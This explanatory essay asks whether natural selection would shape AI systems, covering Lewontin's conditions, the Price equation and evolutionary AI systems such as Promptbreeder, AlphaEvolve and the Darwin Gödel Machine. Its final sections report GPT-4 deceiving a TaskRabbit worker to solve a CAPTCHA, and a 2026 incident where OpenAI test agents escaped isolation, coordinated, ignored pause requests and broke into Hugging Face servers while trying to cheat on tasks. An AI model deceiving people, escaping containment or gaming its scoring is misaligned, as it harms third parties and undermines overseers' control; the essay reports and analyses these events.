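# Would Natural Selection Shape AI Systems as It Shapes Organisms?

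## The claim and what natural selection requires

Natural selection is the process in which heritable variants that leave more copies than their rivals become more common. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace proposed it in 1858 to explain how plants and animals came to suit their surroundings, and later writers have applied it to languages, firms, ideas and artificial intelligence. The popular argument about AI is that animals competing for food, territory and mates have evolved to fight, deceive and cling to life, so if machines compete too, "survival of the fittest" should leave the ruthless ones. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in conversations recorded between 2016 and 2019 that unless people program very capable AI correctly, natural selection will favour the systems that put their own survival first. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich quote him in *The Selfish Machine*.

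A common reply to the popular claim is that an AI's decisive trait is not its physical form but its intelligence, which lies in its program. The human case lends this some support. Boudry and Friederich note that people and their livestock make up more than 96% of the mass of all mammals, although many other species are stronger and faster. But the reply defeats the claim only if natural selection is a contest between bodies, and biologists do not define it that way.

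### Butler's letter of 1863

The claim is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. On 13 June 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler under the pen name "Cellarius". Butler described machines as a new kingdom, beside the vegetable and animal kingdoms, that had advanced from the lever to the steamship Great Eastern far faster than anything living. He expected machines to overtake people, who would become to them what horses and dogs are to us. He ended by calling for every machine to be destroyed at once, though his tone is hard to take wholly at face value.

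Butler wrote that "subservience to the use of man" had taken the place of natural selection among machines, since people build useful machines again and let the others disappear. He expected machines to gain their advantage from their "self-acting power", which would be to them what intellect has been to humans, so even the earliest version of the argument did not rest on strength. He thought reproduction would always remain in human hands, but he hedged almost immediately, since machines already helped to make machines and people had every interest in taking that further.

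Two years later, in an article reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*, Butler took the other side. He called it a mistake to treat machines as animals and to expect them to triumph over mankind. He described them as extra limbs of the human body, and an umbrella or a railway train as something people had added to themselves.

### Fitness is not strength

That second article also contains the most familiar misreading of natural selection. Butler wrote that in nature "the brave and strong" come to the fore while the weak and bad perish. Biologists define fitness as how many copies a variant leaves compared with its rivals, in the surroundings where it lives. A large, powerful animal that needs more food than it can find is unfit. Butler's first letter had offered a better illustration. The watch descended from the cumbersome clocks of the thirteenth century and was smaller and more delicate than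 they were, but he thought it might one day drive clocks to extinction.

Fitness is also a value-neutral term. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) defines it as the growth of a lineage's share of the population. A lineage that makes up 10% of one generation and 20% of the next has a fitness of 2, whether it grew by being fast, by cheating or by being pleasant to others.

### Lewontin's three conditions

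In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to what he called its logical skeleton. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, describes the result as perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. It has three parts:

1. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation).
2. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness).
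3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance).

The list does not include genes. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, required only a correlation between parent and offspring, and noted that a population would evolve whether the correlation came from genes, from other material in the cell or from culture. He did not require scarcity or a struggle either. Suppose that two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than either can use, and that one divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30. From equal numbers, the faster strain makes up 80% of the population after two hours, although neither has taken anything from the other. A difference in the rate of copying is enough for selection, even without the competition that the popular claim about AI emphasizes.

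The list does not include being alive either. Lewontin's example was a set of experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues mixed the chemical building blocks of RNA with a copying enzyme and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Occasional copying errors produced mutants. In the presence of a chemical that interferes with copying, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, and from equal numbers, the mutant would outnumber the ordinary RNA by more than a thousand to one after 41 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant was no fitter than the ordinary RNA.

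The conditions do not always predict whether a population will change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* collects counterexamples, including two variants that leave equal numbers of offspring although one breeds twice as fast, and populations that meet the conditions but do not change because selection holds them at a balance. The philosopher Samir Okasha raised a problem more relevant to AI. Fitness differences and inheritance may both be present without producing change if the parents with the most offspring are the ones whose offspring resemble them least. A developer could create this pattern by copying the most popular model most often and also rewriting it most heavily.

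A program can also gain share by luck, as when a fire in a data centre destroys most copies of its rival. Biologists call this kind of change drift. To exclude it, an earlier *Natural Selection* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires that the variation itself cause the difference in reproduction. With that requirement added, the three conditions are sufficient for natural selection as most of the writers on AI use the term.

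### What gets copied, and who chooses

Richard Dawkins separated two roles that an organism seems to combine. A replicator is anything that gets copied, and the standard example is a gene. A vehicle is the body that carries replicators and acts in ways that help them get copied. A wolf with long legs catches more prey, and although the legs die with the wolf, its cubs inherit the genes for them. The philosopher David Hull preferred the word "interactor" for the second role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* explains an interactor as an entity that interacts with its environment as a whole, causing some replicators to leave more copies than others.

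Robots fighting over electricity are vehicles, and picturing them leaves out what would pass from one generation of robots to the next. That inheritance doesn't require exact copies, since similarity across generations is enough for evolutionary change. Hendrycks (2023) uses this looser standard in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, a modern statement of the popular claim. He counts a new AI as inheriting from an older one even when its developers train it from scratch, provided that they reuse the older system's design or training data.

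Darwin explained natural selection by comparing it with the work of breeders. In artificial selection, people choose which variants will reproduce, according to some quality they want. In natural selection, variants spread because they survive and reproduce better in their surroundings, without anyone choosing them. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, which is one reason people who argue about "natural selection" among AI systems can misunderstand each other. Butler's "subservience to the use of man" is artificial selection, and Boudry and Friederich base their answer to Hendrycks on a similar comparison, with domesticated animals.

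Darwin warned, however, that breeders who select for one trait will almost certainly modify other parts of the animal without meaning to, because traits tend to be linked.

### Weights, training and agents

A present-day AI model consists largely of a long list of numbers, called weights, which determine what output it gives for any input. Developers set the weights by training the model. They run it on examples or tasks, measure its error or reward, adjust the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error or raises the reward, and repeat this many times. This method is called gradient descent. An AI agent is a model combined with instructions and tools, such as a web browser, so that it can pursue a task over many steps. A model is copied by copying a file, and the copy is identical to the original unless somebody alters it.

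### The Price equation

Lewontin's conditions indicate whether selection can occur. They do not indicate how strong it is, or whether something else cancels it. For that, biologists use an equation that George Price published in 1970, after earlier careers as a chemist and a science journalist. It concerns the average value of some trait, z, in a population whose members each leave w copies:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / mean w + E(w × Δz) / mean w

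The left side is the change to be explained, the difference between the average trait among the copies and the average among the originals. The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance between the number of copies an individual leaves and its trait. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies, negative when they leave fewer, and zero when the two have no linear relation. In the other term, which biologists call the transmission term, E means the average over all the originals, and Δz is the difference between an individual's trait and the average trait of its own copies. Multiplying by w gives more weight to individuals that leave many copies. Dividing both terms by the mean number of copies removes the effect of population growth, since a population that doubles in size without changing its make-up has not evolved.

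The derivation starts with the average trait among the copies, which is E(w × (z + Δz)) / mean w because each original counts once for every copy it leaves. Subtracting the old average, E(z), and using the definition Cov(w, z) = E(w × z) − mean w × E(z) gives the equation.

To illustrate each term, suppose that 50 of 100 AI agents have some trait, such as a habit of flattering their users. Users or developers copy each agent with the trait 3 times and each agent without it 2 times, and the copies then replace the originals. The trait counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, so its average is the share of agents that have it.

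| | Originals | Copies, no editing | Copies, with editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the trait | 50 | 150 | 120 |
| Without the trait | 50 | 100 | 130 |
| Share with the trait | 50% | 60% | 48% |

The mean number of copies is 2.5 and the covariance is 0.25, so the selection term is 0.25 / 2.5, or 10 percentage points. If every copy is faithful, the transmission term is zero and the share rises from 50% to 60%.

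Now suppose that developers remove the trait from 20% of the copies that would have carried it. Agents with the trait still produce 50% more copies, so selection is as strong as before. But Δz is now −0.2 for those agents, the average of w × Δz is −0.3, and the transmission term is −0.3 / 2.5, or minus 12 points. Editing during copying therefore outweighs selection, and the share falls to 48%. If the developers had removed the trait from one copy in six, the two terms would have cancelled exactly, and an observer who looked only at the totals would have seen no sign of selection.

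Most populations go through more than one round. If the same rates hold in every later round, the trait's share in this example keeps falling, but only to 40%, where selection and editing balance. To eliminate the trait, the developers would have to remove it from at least a third of the copies in each round. So a correction that lowers the trait's share in the first round may never eliminate it, and the share that remains depends on how large an advantage the trait confers.

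The example also shows that evolution does not always make populations fitter. The mean number of copies in the next round rises from 2.5 to 2.6 with faithful copying, in line with a theorem of the statistician R. A. Fisher, but falls to 2.48 with editing. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, considers what would follow if AI systems designed their own successors. Most genetic mutations are small, but an AI might design a successor that has little in common with it, so the transmission term could be large. In his model, people decide how much computing power each design receives, which fixes its fitness, but they do not control what successors the systems propose. Average fitness may then fall, even towards zero. To prove that it approaches the highest reachable value, Harris has to add assumptions, chiefly that fitness has an upper limit and that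 every system has some minimum chance of starting a line of successors just like itself.

Nothing in the equation refers to biology, so it can also be applied to AI training. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treated a language model's possible answers as the population and the change in each answer's probability after a training step as its fitness. They trained a small model, with half a billion weights, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test. Deference itself was not rewarded, but it was associated with correct answers, and the selection term captures any such association. The equation's estimates closely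 tracked the measured change. The experiment was small and involved selection among a single model's answers, so it did not test whether whole models spread or die out as organisms do.

Some biologists think the equation explains very little. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield called it the equivalent of a tautology, and Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues likened it to a footballer's advice that the way to win is to score one goal more than the opponent. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, accepts that it is an identity, true of any two populations that can be matched up, and values it for separating selection from everything else. Gardner likewise treats it as a definition of selection, not a forecast. On either view, the equation did not supply the 3 copies, the 2 copies or the 20% in the example above. Anyone who expects competition to make AI systems ruthless therefore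 has to give reasons for thinking that ruthless systems will leave more copies and that developers will not remove the ruthlessness faster than it spreads.

### Three separate questions

The popular claim combines three questions that can have different answers: whether selection acts on AI systems, what it acts on (the weights, the designs and training data behind them, the instructions people give to agents, or the bodies of robots), and whether it produces dangerous goals. Hendrycks answers yes to the first question and uses that answer to argue for a yes to the third. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection but doubt that selfishness follows. The conditions don't settle this disagreement, because RNA in a test tube, lapdogs, and lions that kill their rivals' cubs all meet them equally.

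## How AI systems are copied, changed and selected

Whether AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection depends partly on what counts as an individual. A chatbot company may run the same weights on thousands of machines, write separate instructions for different customers, let some customers train their own versions, and base much of the design on a rival's published research. Weights, customers' versions, instructions and designs can all vary, spread and disappear, but by different routes and at very different speeds.

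### Four candidates for selection

Developers copy a model's weights onto more machines as they gain customers, and anyone can download weights that a developer has published. New variants come from training or from merging, which combines the weights of existing models into a new one. Sakana AI's *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* describes an evolutionary system based on merging, with a population of specialized models instead of a single large one. Managers at a commercial developer decide which versions to release and retire based on test results, running costs and sales. With published weights, thousands of users separately choose which models to use, and none of them needs a view on how the whole population is changing.

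A fine-tuned variant is a copy of an existing model that someone has trained further on a smaller set of examples, such as a hospital's letters. Hendrycks expects individuals, companies and armies all to want customized models, and he counts this as a main source of variation. Of the four candidates, a fine-tuned variant comes closest to an animal's offspring, because it has an identifiable parent, differs from it in a limited way and can be used to make further variants. The customer usually decides whether to keep the variant by comparing it with the original on their own work. But these lineages are often short. When a better general model appears, the customer tends to fine-tune that one on the same examples and drop the old variant, along with its weights.

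An agent's prompts and code can change while its weights stay the same. The prompt is the model's written instructions. The code around the model, called a scaffold or harness, determines which tools the model can use, what it keeps in memory and how often it may retry. Anyone with access can copy the prompts and code in seconds, change a line and run the result, and the model itself can propose changes. Developers keep the versions that do well on tests or in use, and other people copy versions they hear good things about. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to assess this surrounding system, as well as the model, for its capacity to evolve.

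Developers can copy an AI system's design, including its network structure, training method and choice of data, without exchanging any files. The transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, spread this way after researchers published it in 2017. Researchers create new variants, and managers decide which to adopt, often by watching which designs seem to work for competitors. Copies of a design are hard to count. If a company trains ten models on a borrowed design, it is unclear whether the design has left one copy or ten, and without an agreed count its fitness has no definite value. Boudry and Friederich mention empires as a similar case. Some empires grow at the expense of others, but it is unclear when an empire has reproduced, so they count as marginal examples of natural selection.

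### How AI inheritance differs from biological inheritance

Cells copy DNA with roughly one error per 100,000 letters, then correct nearly all of those errors. Boudry and Friederich cite a final rate of at most one error per ten billion letters. At that rate, copying a genome of three billion letters, about the size of the human genome, would introduce a new error about one time in three. These rare errors supply much of the variation that evolution depends on.

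Computers check files as they copy them, so a copied model is normally identical to the original. Exact copying produces no new variants, so selection can only change how common the existing ones are, and it stops when the best of them has replaced the rest. Most computer viruses replicate without any source of variation, as Boudry and Friederich note. Selection can make the fastest-spreading virus more common, but it cannot improve that virus. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks does not make clear whether variation in AI will come from copying errors or from designers. In present-day systems, variation comes almost entirely from designers and the models they use to help them.

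AI systems can also inherit acquired traits. In animals, the cells that become eggs and sperm are separate from the rest of the body, so a blacksmith's children do not inherit the muscles he built at the forge. A model has no such separation. People copy the same weights that produce its behavior, so every later copy includes whatever further training added. Notes that an agent saves to a file are also inherited if the file is copied along with the agent.

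The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels regard this as one reason to worry. The abstract of their 2026 paper, which The Living Library reprinted, defines "evolvable AI" as systems whose components, learning rules or conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They propose treating variants of a model as genetic material. According to an announcement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, evolvable AI would have two advantages over organisms, because it could inherit acquired traits and could improve by design without waiting for a useful random mutation.

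Horizontal transfer, the passing of traits between lineages, is common in bacteria but much less important in animals. It is routine among AI companies, which read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and imitate each other's products. Boudry and Friederich argue that this tangles the lines of descent so much that natural selection "loses traction". Müller and his co-authors draw the opposite conclusion, comparing AI with bacteria that pick up useful genes from their neighbours. According to Stuff, they argue that a language model could predict which functions it needs to replicate and survive, then find and incorporate code that provides them.

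These two conclusions are compatible. If companies copy a successful feature from one another, its spread no longer depends on the success of the company or model that had it first, and a family tree of models will not predict it. But the feature can still be under selection, just as genes for antibiotic resistance move between species of bacteria and still spread in hospitals. Horizontal transfer therefore weakens selection between whole lineages, while selection on individual traits continues, often faster than before.

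The remaining differences concern how variants arise. Mutations occur regardless of what an organism needs, whereas engineers understand their systems well enough to guess which changes will help, though their understanding is far from complete. Boudry and Friederich compare this to aircraft design, which advanced partly by trial and error and partly through knowledge of aerodynamics. Engineers can also make large changes at once. Biological evolution mostly proceeds by small changes, with occasional exceptions such as the duplication of a whole chromosome, and each intermediate form has to survive and reproduce. A developer can discard a design and start again without having to sell any intermediate version.

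### How Darwinian is the process?

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith treated natural selection as a matter of degree. He placed populations in an imaginary space whose dimensions measure how closely they resemble textbook cases of it. Boudry and Friederich use this framework to argue that AI development lies some distance from those cases, even if it satisfies Lewontin's minimal conditions. On these dimensions, commercial models and laboratory-evolved programs compare roughly as follows.

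| Dimension | Animals | Models on the market | Programs in a laboratory search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of copying | High, with rare errors | Practically exact | Exact, followed by deliberate edits |
| Source of variation | Mutation and sex | Training and design | Edits by a language model |
| Smoothness: do small changes have small effects? | Usually | Usually, for weights | Often not, since one wrong character can stop a program |
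| Does success depend on the individual's own traits? | Mostly | Partly | Almost entirely |
| Do special cells or parts handle reproduction? | Yes | No | No |

The two kinds of AI population differ most in the row about success. In a laboratory search, every program faces the same test and little else affects the outcome, whereas a product on the market can spread for reasons unrelated to its quality. Hendrycks gives the example of Microsoft's Internet Explorer, which had an advantage because some websites required it and users could not remove it from their computers. To the extent that an AI model spreads because it comes installed on a phone, its success is weak evidence of which traits selection favours.

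Boudry and Friederich think that how far intelligent agents direct the process matters more than any of these dimensions. People can direct both which variants arise and which ones continue, and Boudry and Friederich think the second matters more. Even if mutations were random, the process would still go where the selector wanted, as long as the selector kept only the suitable variants.

Selection can be strong even in a population that is low on these dimensions. Dog breeders direct the process closely, and they have changed dogs faster than wolves usually change in the wild. But the dimensions do affect how much one can borrow from biology. The argument "animals evolved this trait, so AI systems will too" is stronger for a population near the textbook cases than for one in which people choose the variants, rewrite them and swap parts between them.

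### Promptbreeder

Some AI methods run evolution literally, with a population, mutations and a fitness test, so we can see exactly what varies and who does the selecting. In an early example from the period of large language models, a team at Google DeepMind built *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) to automate the search for good prompts. The wording of a prompt can strongly affect how well a model reasons, and people were still finding good wordings by hand.

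The population had 50 units. Each unit typically contained two task-prompts, which tell the model how to approach a question, and a mutation-prompt, which tells the model how to rewrite a task-prompt. An example of a mutation-prompt is "Make a variant of the prompt." One round of selection worked as follows:

1. The program drew two units and scored their task-prompts on 100 random questions with known answers.
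2. It deleted the unit with the lower score.
3. It copied the winner, mutated the copy and put it in the loser's place.

The language model carried out the mutation. In the simplest case, the program joined the mutation-prompt M to the task-prompt P and gave both to the model, whose reply became the new task-prompt:

P′ = LLM(M + P)

The mutation-prompts evolved too. The program gave the model a mutation-prompt M and a fixed instruction H to summarize and improve it, which produced a new mutation-prompt, M′ = LLM(H + M). A mutation-prompt that tended to make task-prompts worse would disappear along with the units that contained it.

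The program chose at random among nine kinds of mutation. Two features have no close counterpart in animals. One is a kind of mutation that Fernando and colleagues called "Lamarckian", after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that organisms pass on traits they acquire in life. The program showed the model some worked solutions that had led to correct answers and prompted it to infer the instruction behind them. The inferred instruction became a new task-prompt, so the results of a unit's activity affected what it passed on. The other is that, after each mutation, a task-prompt had a 10% chance of being replaced by one from elsewhere in the population, with preference for those that had scored well.

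A typical run lasted 20 to 30 generations. On eight sets of arithmetic and commonsense questions, the evolved prompts beat Plan-and-Solve, a leading hand-written method, when both used the same model and no worked examples. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the evolved prompt scored 83.9% and Plan-and-Solve scored 60.5%. That evolved prompt was the word "SOLUTION" and a stray quotation mark, which an engineer would not have designed. On a hate-speech dataset, a pair of long evolved prompts scored 89%, while a simple hand-written one scored 80%.

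The researchers set the fitness test by choosing questions with known answers, but they did not choose the winning prompts. The stray quotation mark shows that researchers can control the test and still have little control over the form of the winning prompt.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, evolves a population of computer programs. Each program encodes a possible solution to a problem, such as a method of scheduling work in a data centre. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a loop in which a generator made of language models rewrites some of the better programs and an evaluator scores the results. The user usually supplies the evaluator.

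*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applied AlphaEvolve to calculations on encrypted data. According to the paper, a new program must run correctly and rank near the top to enter the database from which the generator draws its next parents. Keeping only the highest scorers would soon fill the database with near-copies of one program, so AlphaEvolve uses techniques that preserve variety. One evolves separate subpopulations side by side, like animals on different islands. Another, MAP-Elites, keeps the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

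Google DeepMind's best-known result with AlphaEvolve was a procedure for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI systems for science, also lists applications to data-centre scheduling, circuit design and the low-level code that multiplies matrices on chips. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, though its developers could not run the two systems under the same conditions.

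Users control fitness, but doing so takes work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems. A user had to describe the problem, supply a simple starting program and specify what counted as a better solution. The experts spent many months revising these specifications, because they did not realize they had left out constraints until they saw what the system produced. An automatic evaluator applies only the criteria in its code, whereas a dog breeder can reject a puppy for a fault that nobody had listed in advance. The evaluator may also have scored thousands of programs before anyone looks at one.

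### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In Promptbreeder and AlphaEvolve, the evolving text is separate from the system that rewrites it, except for the mutation-prompts. The Darwin Gödel Machine removes most of this separation. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced proof with testing in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

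The system evolved the code of an agent that writes software, but the weights of the model inside the agent never changed. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each round, the system picked a parent and was more likely to choose an agent that had scored well and had few offspring. A model used the parent's logs from earlier tests to propose a new feature, which the parent then added to a copy of its own code. If the new agent ran and could still edit code, it joined an archive of possible parents.

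The test used programming tasks from one of two public benchmarks, SWE-bench or Polyglot. To save money, the researchers gave each new agent 10 tasks and gave it more only if it passed. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench. On Polyglot, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark result is the better estimate, because picking the top scorer out of dozens on a short test favours agents that happened to suit that test.

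The improvements were ordinary software engineering. Agents could now view a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, make several attempts at a task, and have a second model choose the best attempt. These changes also helped when the agents ran on models other than the one they had evolved with. When the researchers ran the best SWE-bench agent on a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of tasks, against 19.0% for the original agent with the same model. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the gain was smaller, from 23.0% to 33.0%. The value of agent code therefore depends heavily on the model it runs with, much as a gene's effect depends on an animal's other genes.

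Despite its name, the system differs from natural selection in one important way, because working agents do not die out. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance of producing offspring. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. In nature, a lineage that becomes less fit than its rivals often disappears before it can recover. The archive kept these two agents, and their descendants outscored all earlier agents. In a comparison run without an archive, where each new agent had to build on the latest one, a single bad change made further progress harder.

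Zhang and colleagues chose the benchmarks and wrote the rule for picking parents, and the agents could not change either. The researchers reported no sign of harmful behaviour, but warned that if a benchmark omits a property people care about, such as safety, repeated self-modification could make the problem worse.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Later systems have changed each part of this procedure. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine, also from 2025, chooses parents by estimating how well an agent's whole clade (the agent and all its descendants) will do. An agent with a mediocre score can therefore become a favoured parent if its descendants do well. Group-Evolving Agents, a 2026 system from the University of California, Santa Barbara, adds horizontal transfer. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it selects two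 parents at a time and pools their code changes, logs and test results, and each agent then draws on the pool to plan its next modification.

Live-SWE-Agent, another system from 2025, rewrites its own tools while working on a software problem. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes this as evolution, but it is closer to learning in an animal, because a single agent changes itself and there are no rival variants.

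At Sakana AI, Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026) applied evolution to model weights. Their system, AC/DC, produces new language models by merging existing ones and also generates new test tasks, so that models and tasks evolve together. Researchers still design the procedure that generates the tasks, but they no longer write the tests themselves. Of the systems described here, AC/DC gives people the least direct control over the fitness test.

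*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that makes more of the agent editable. The original used a fixed procedure to turn test logs into proposals for new features. In the successor, that procedure is part of the code that agents can rewrite. The new system's gains on Polyglot were similar to the original's, although nobody had tailored it to programming. It also improved at reviewing research papers and at designing rewards for robots. Agents from those two fields were then good at producing agents that grade mathematics solutions, and the benefit came almost entirely from the part that modifies agents. The researchers kept the evaluation fixed throughout. They also fixed the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments, but report preliminary results from letting the system improve it.

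### Can AI generations pass in minutes?

Hendrycks argues that evolution could shape AI far faster than it shapes animals, because evolutionary change depends on the number of generations, and AI could go through several generations in minutes. He suggests that millions or billions of generations could pass in a human lifetime. Over 80 years, a million generations would average 42 minutes each, and a billion would average about two and a half seconds.

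Copying a file can be that fast, but an evolutionary generation has to include more than copying. Someone or something has to produce a new variant, and the variant has to run long enough for its performance to affect whether it gets copied. In one measured example, a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench produced 80 agents in about two weeks, two at a time, so each agent took roughly 8.4 hours. The other times in this table are round figures for illustration.

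| What changes | Time for one generation | Generations in 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model, trained from scratch | 3 months | 320 |
| A fine-tuned variant | 1 day | 29,000 |
| A Darwin Gödel Machine agent | 8.4 hours | 83,000 |
| A prompt with a short automatic test | 5 minutes | 8.4 million |

Hendrycks's lower figure is therefore realistic for prompts but currently wrong for the weights of leading models, whose generations pass only about a hundred times faster than human ones. Today's training times do not refute his prediction, because it was about future systems that edit themselves as easily as any other program. But for the prediction to come true, producing good new weights would have to take far less computation than training from scratch.

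Fast generations also achieve little without a supply of useful variants. Automatic Prompt Engineer, an earlier method of improving prompts, gained almost nothing after three rounds, and Fernando and colleagues gave Promptbreeder many kinds of mutation largely to avoid this problem. Speed depends on the fitness test too. A computer can check an arithmetic answer at once, but a company may need months to find out whether an agent has managed its customers well. Evolution will therefore tend to be quickest where success is easiest to score automatically. So far, it has mostly changed parts of AI systems other than the model's weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, produced 80 new agents in two weeks without changing the model inside them.

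## Why the program matters more than the body, and where the body still counts

In the systems described so far, prompts, code or weights changed from one generation to the next. None of these has a body, apart from the computers that run it. The common reply to the popular claim is that an AI succeeds through its program and not its physical form, which fits these systems. But that reply makes two claims. One is that later generations inherit the program and not the machine. The other is that a program can have large effects on the world without a strong body. These claims need different evidence, because a body could add a great deal to an AI's power and still not be passed on.

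### From genes to files

An animal's genes depend on a living body. If a wolf dies before it breeds, its own copies of its genes die too. A program also needs hardware, but it does not need any particular machine. The argument for the program builds on this difference:

1. A program can run on any machine with suitable chips and enough memory.
2. Copies on different machines are identical, so the loss of one machine destroys neither the program nor what it learned in training.
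3. Developers who build a successor reuse the older system's weights, code, design or training data. They do not need its computers.
4. The traits that persist and spread are therefore traits of the program.

It is fair to say that the program matters more than the body in today's chatbots and agents. A program can outlast the machine it runs on, just as genes, the replicators in animals, outlast bodies. But a program's copies also inherit its training, so a new copy can start work at once, whereas a wolf cub needs many months to grow up.

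Hardware still affects which programs spread. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, far more than a home graphics card can hold. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on a good one. If people with home computers do most of the copying, the smaller model may spread further even though the larger one gives better answers. Hardware then acts as climate does for plants, in that it helps determine which variants do well, but the variants do not pass it on.

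### The comparison with humans

Boudry and Friederich attribute human dominance over stronger animals mainly to collective intelligence. A lone, unarmed person would probably lose a fight with a leopard, but groups with spears, fire and generations of hunting knowledge drove large predators out of much of the world.

History supports this emphasis on groups. People with brains about as large as ours have existed for some 200,000 years, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and steam power about 300 years ago. In that time people accumulated knowledge and formed larger societies, while their brains did not grow. If AI is similar, its influence will depend as much on how many copies are running and how well they share what they find as on the intelligence of a single system.

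Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on human decisions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the worry that people could end up in the same position if they build machines more intelligent than themselves.

The body still matters in the human example, because human intelligence works through a body that can grip, throw and make tools. Dolphins are intelligent and live in groups, but they have flippers instead of hands and have never developed technology. The comparison suggests that an unimpressive body is enough if it can use tools, so an AI without a body would need some substitute for hands.

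### Acting without a body

Powerful people do little of their own physical work. A general or a company director gives orders, approves payments and persuades others, and software can do all of these things by sending messages. It can reach other computers through networks, including some that control factories and power stations. It can also use money. Programs already place many of the orders on stock exchanges, and an agent with access to an account could rent computers or hire workers. Software can also persuade people to do things it can't do itself. In a test that OpenAI reported in 2023, its model GPT-4, with some help from researchers, claimed to have poor eyesight and got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out.

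In July 2026, software acted through networks on a much larger scale, and without anyone directing it to. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced the models' usual safeguards to see what they could do, and had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release.

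TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate, had expected to find that a few agents had broken out separately. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she lists the scale first among the things she got wrong.

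The public record comes from two reports of 26 August, one by OpenAI and one by outside investigators. Two employees of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI, whose models were responsible, is the main source for what happened before and after that week, including during training.

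The agents behaved in some ways like a human organization. Some looked for weaknesses while others coordinated. When one agent asked the rest to wait while it prepared its next step, they did, but at other times agents ignored requests to pause or got in each other's way. None of this required a robot. The agents pooled discoveries and computing power from tests that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. Boudry and Friederich credit this kind of collective intelligence for human dominance.

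The incident is much weaker evidence about animal-like motives. OpenAI traces it largely to agents trying to cheat on very hard tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed but believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

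The incident also illustrates how a trait acquired in training can pass to many agents at once through shared weights. A training run that contributed to the research model had reinforced related cheating, such as searching for hidden files, and OpenAI found that such cheating became more frequent during the run.

### Robots that a robot built

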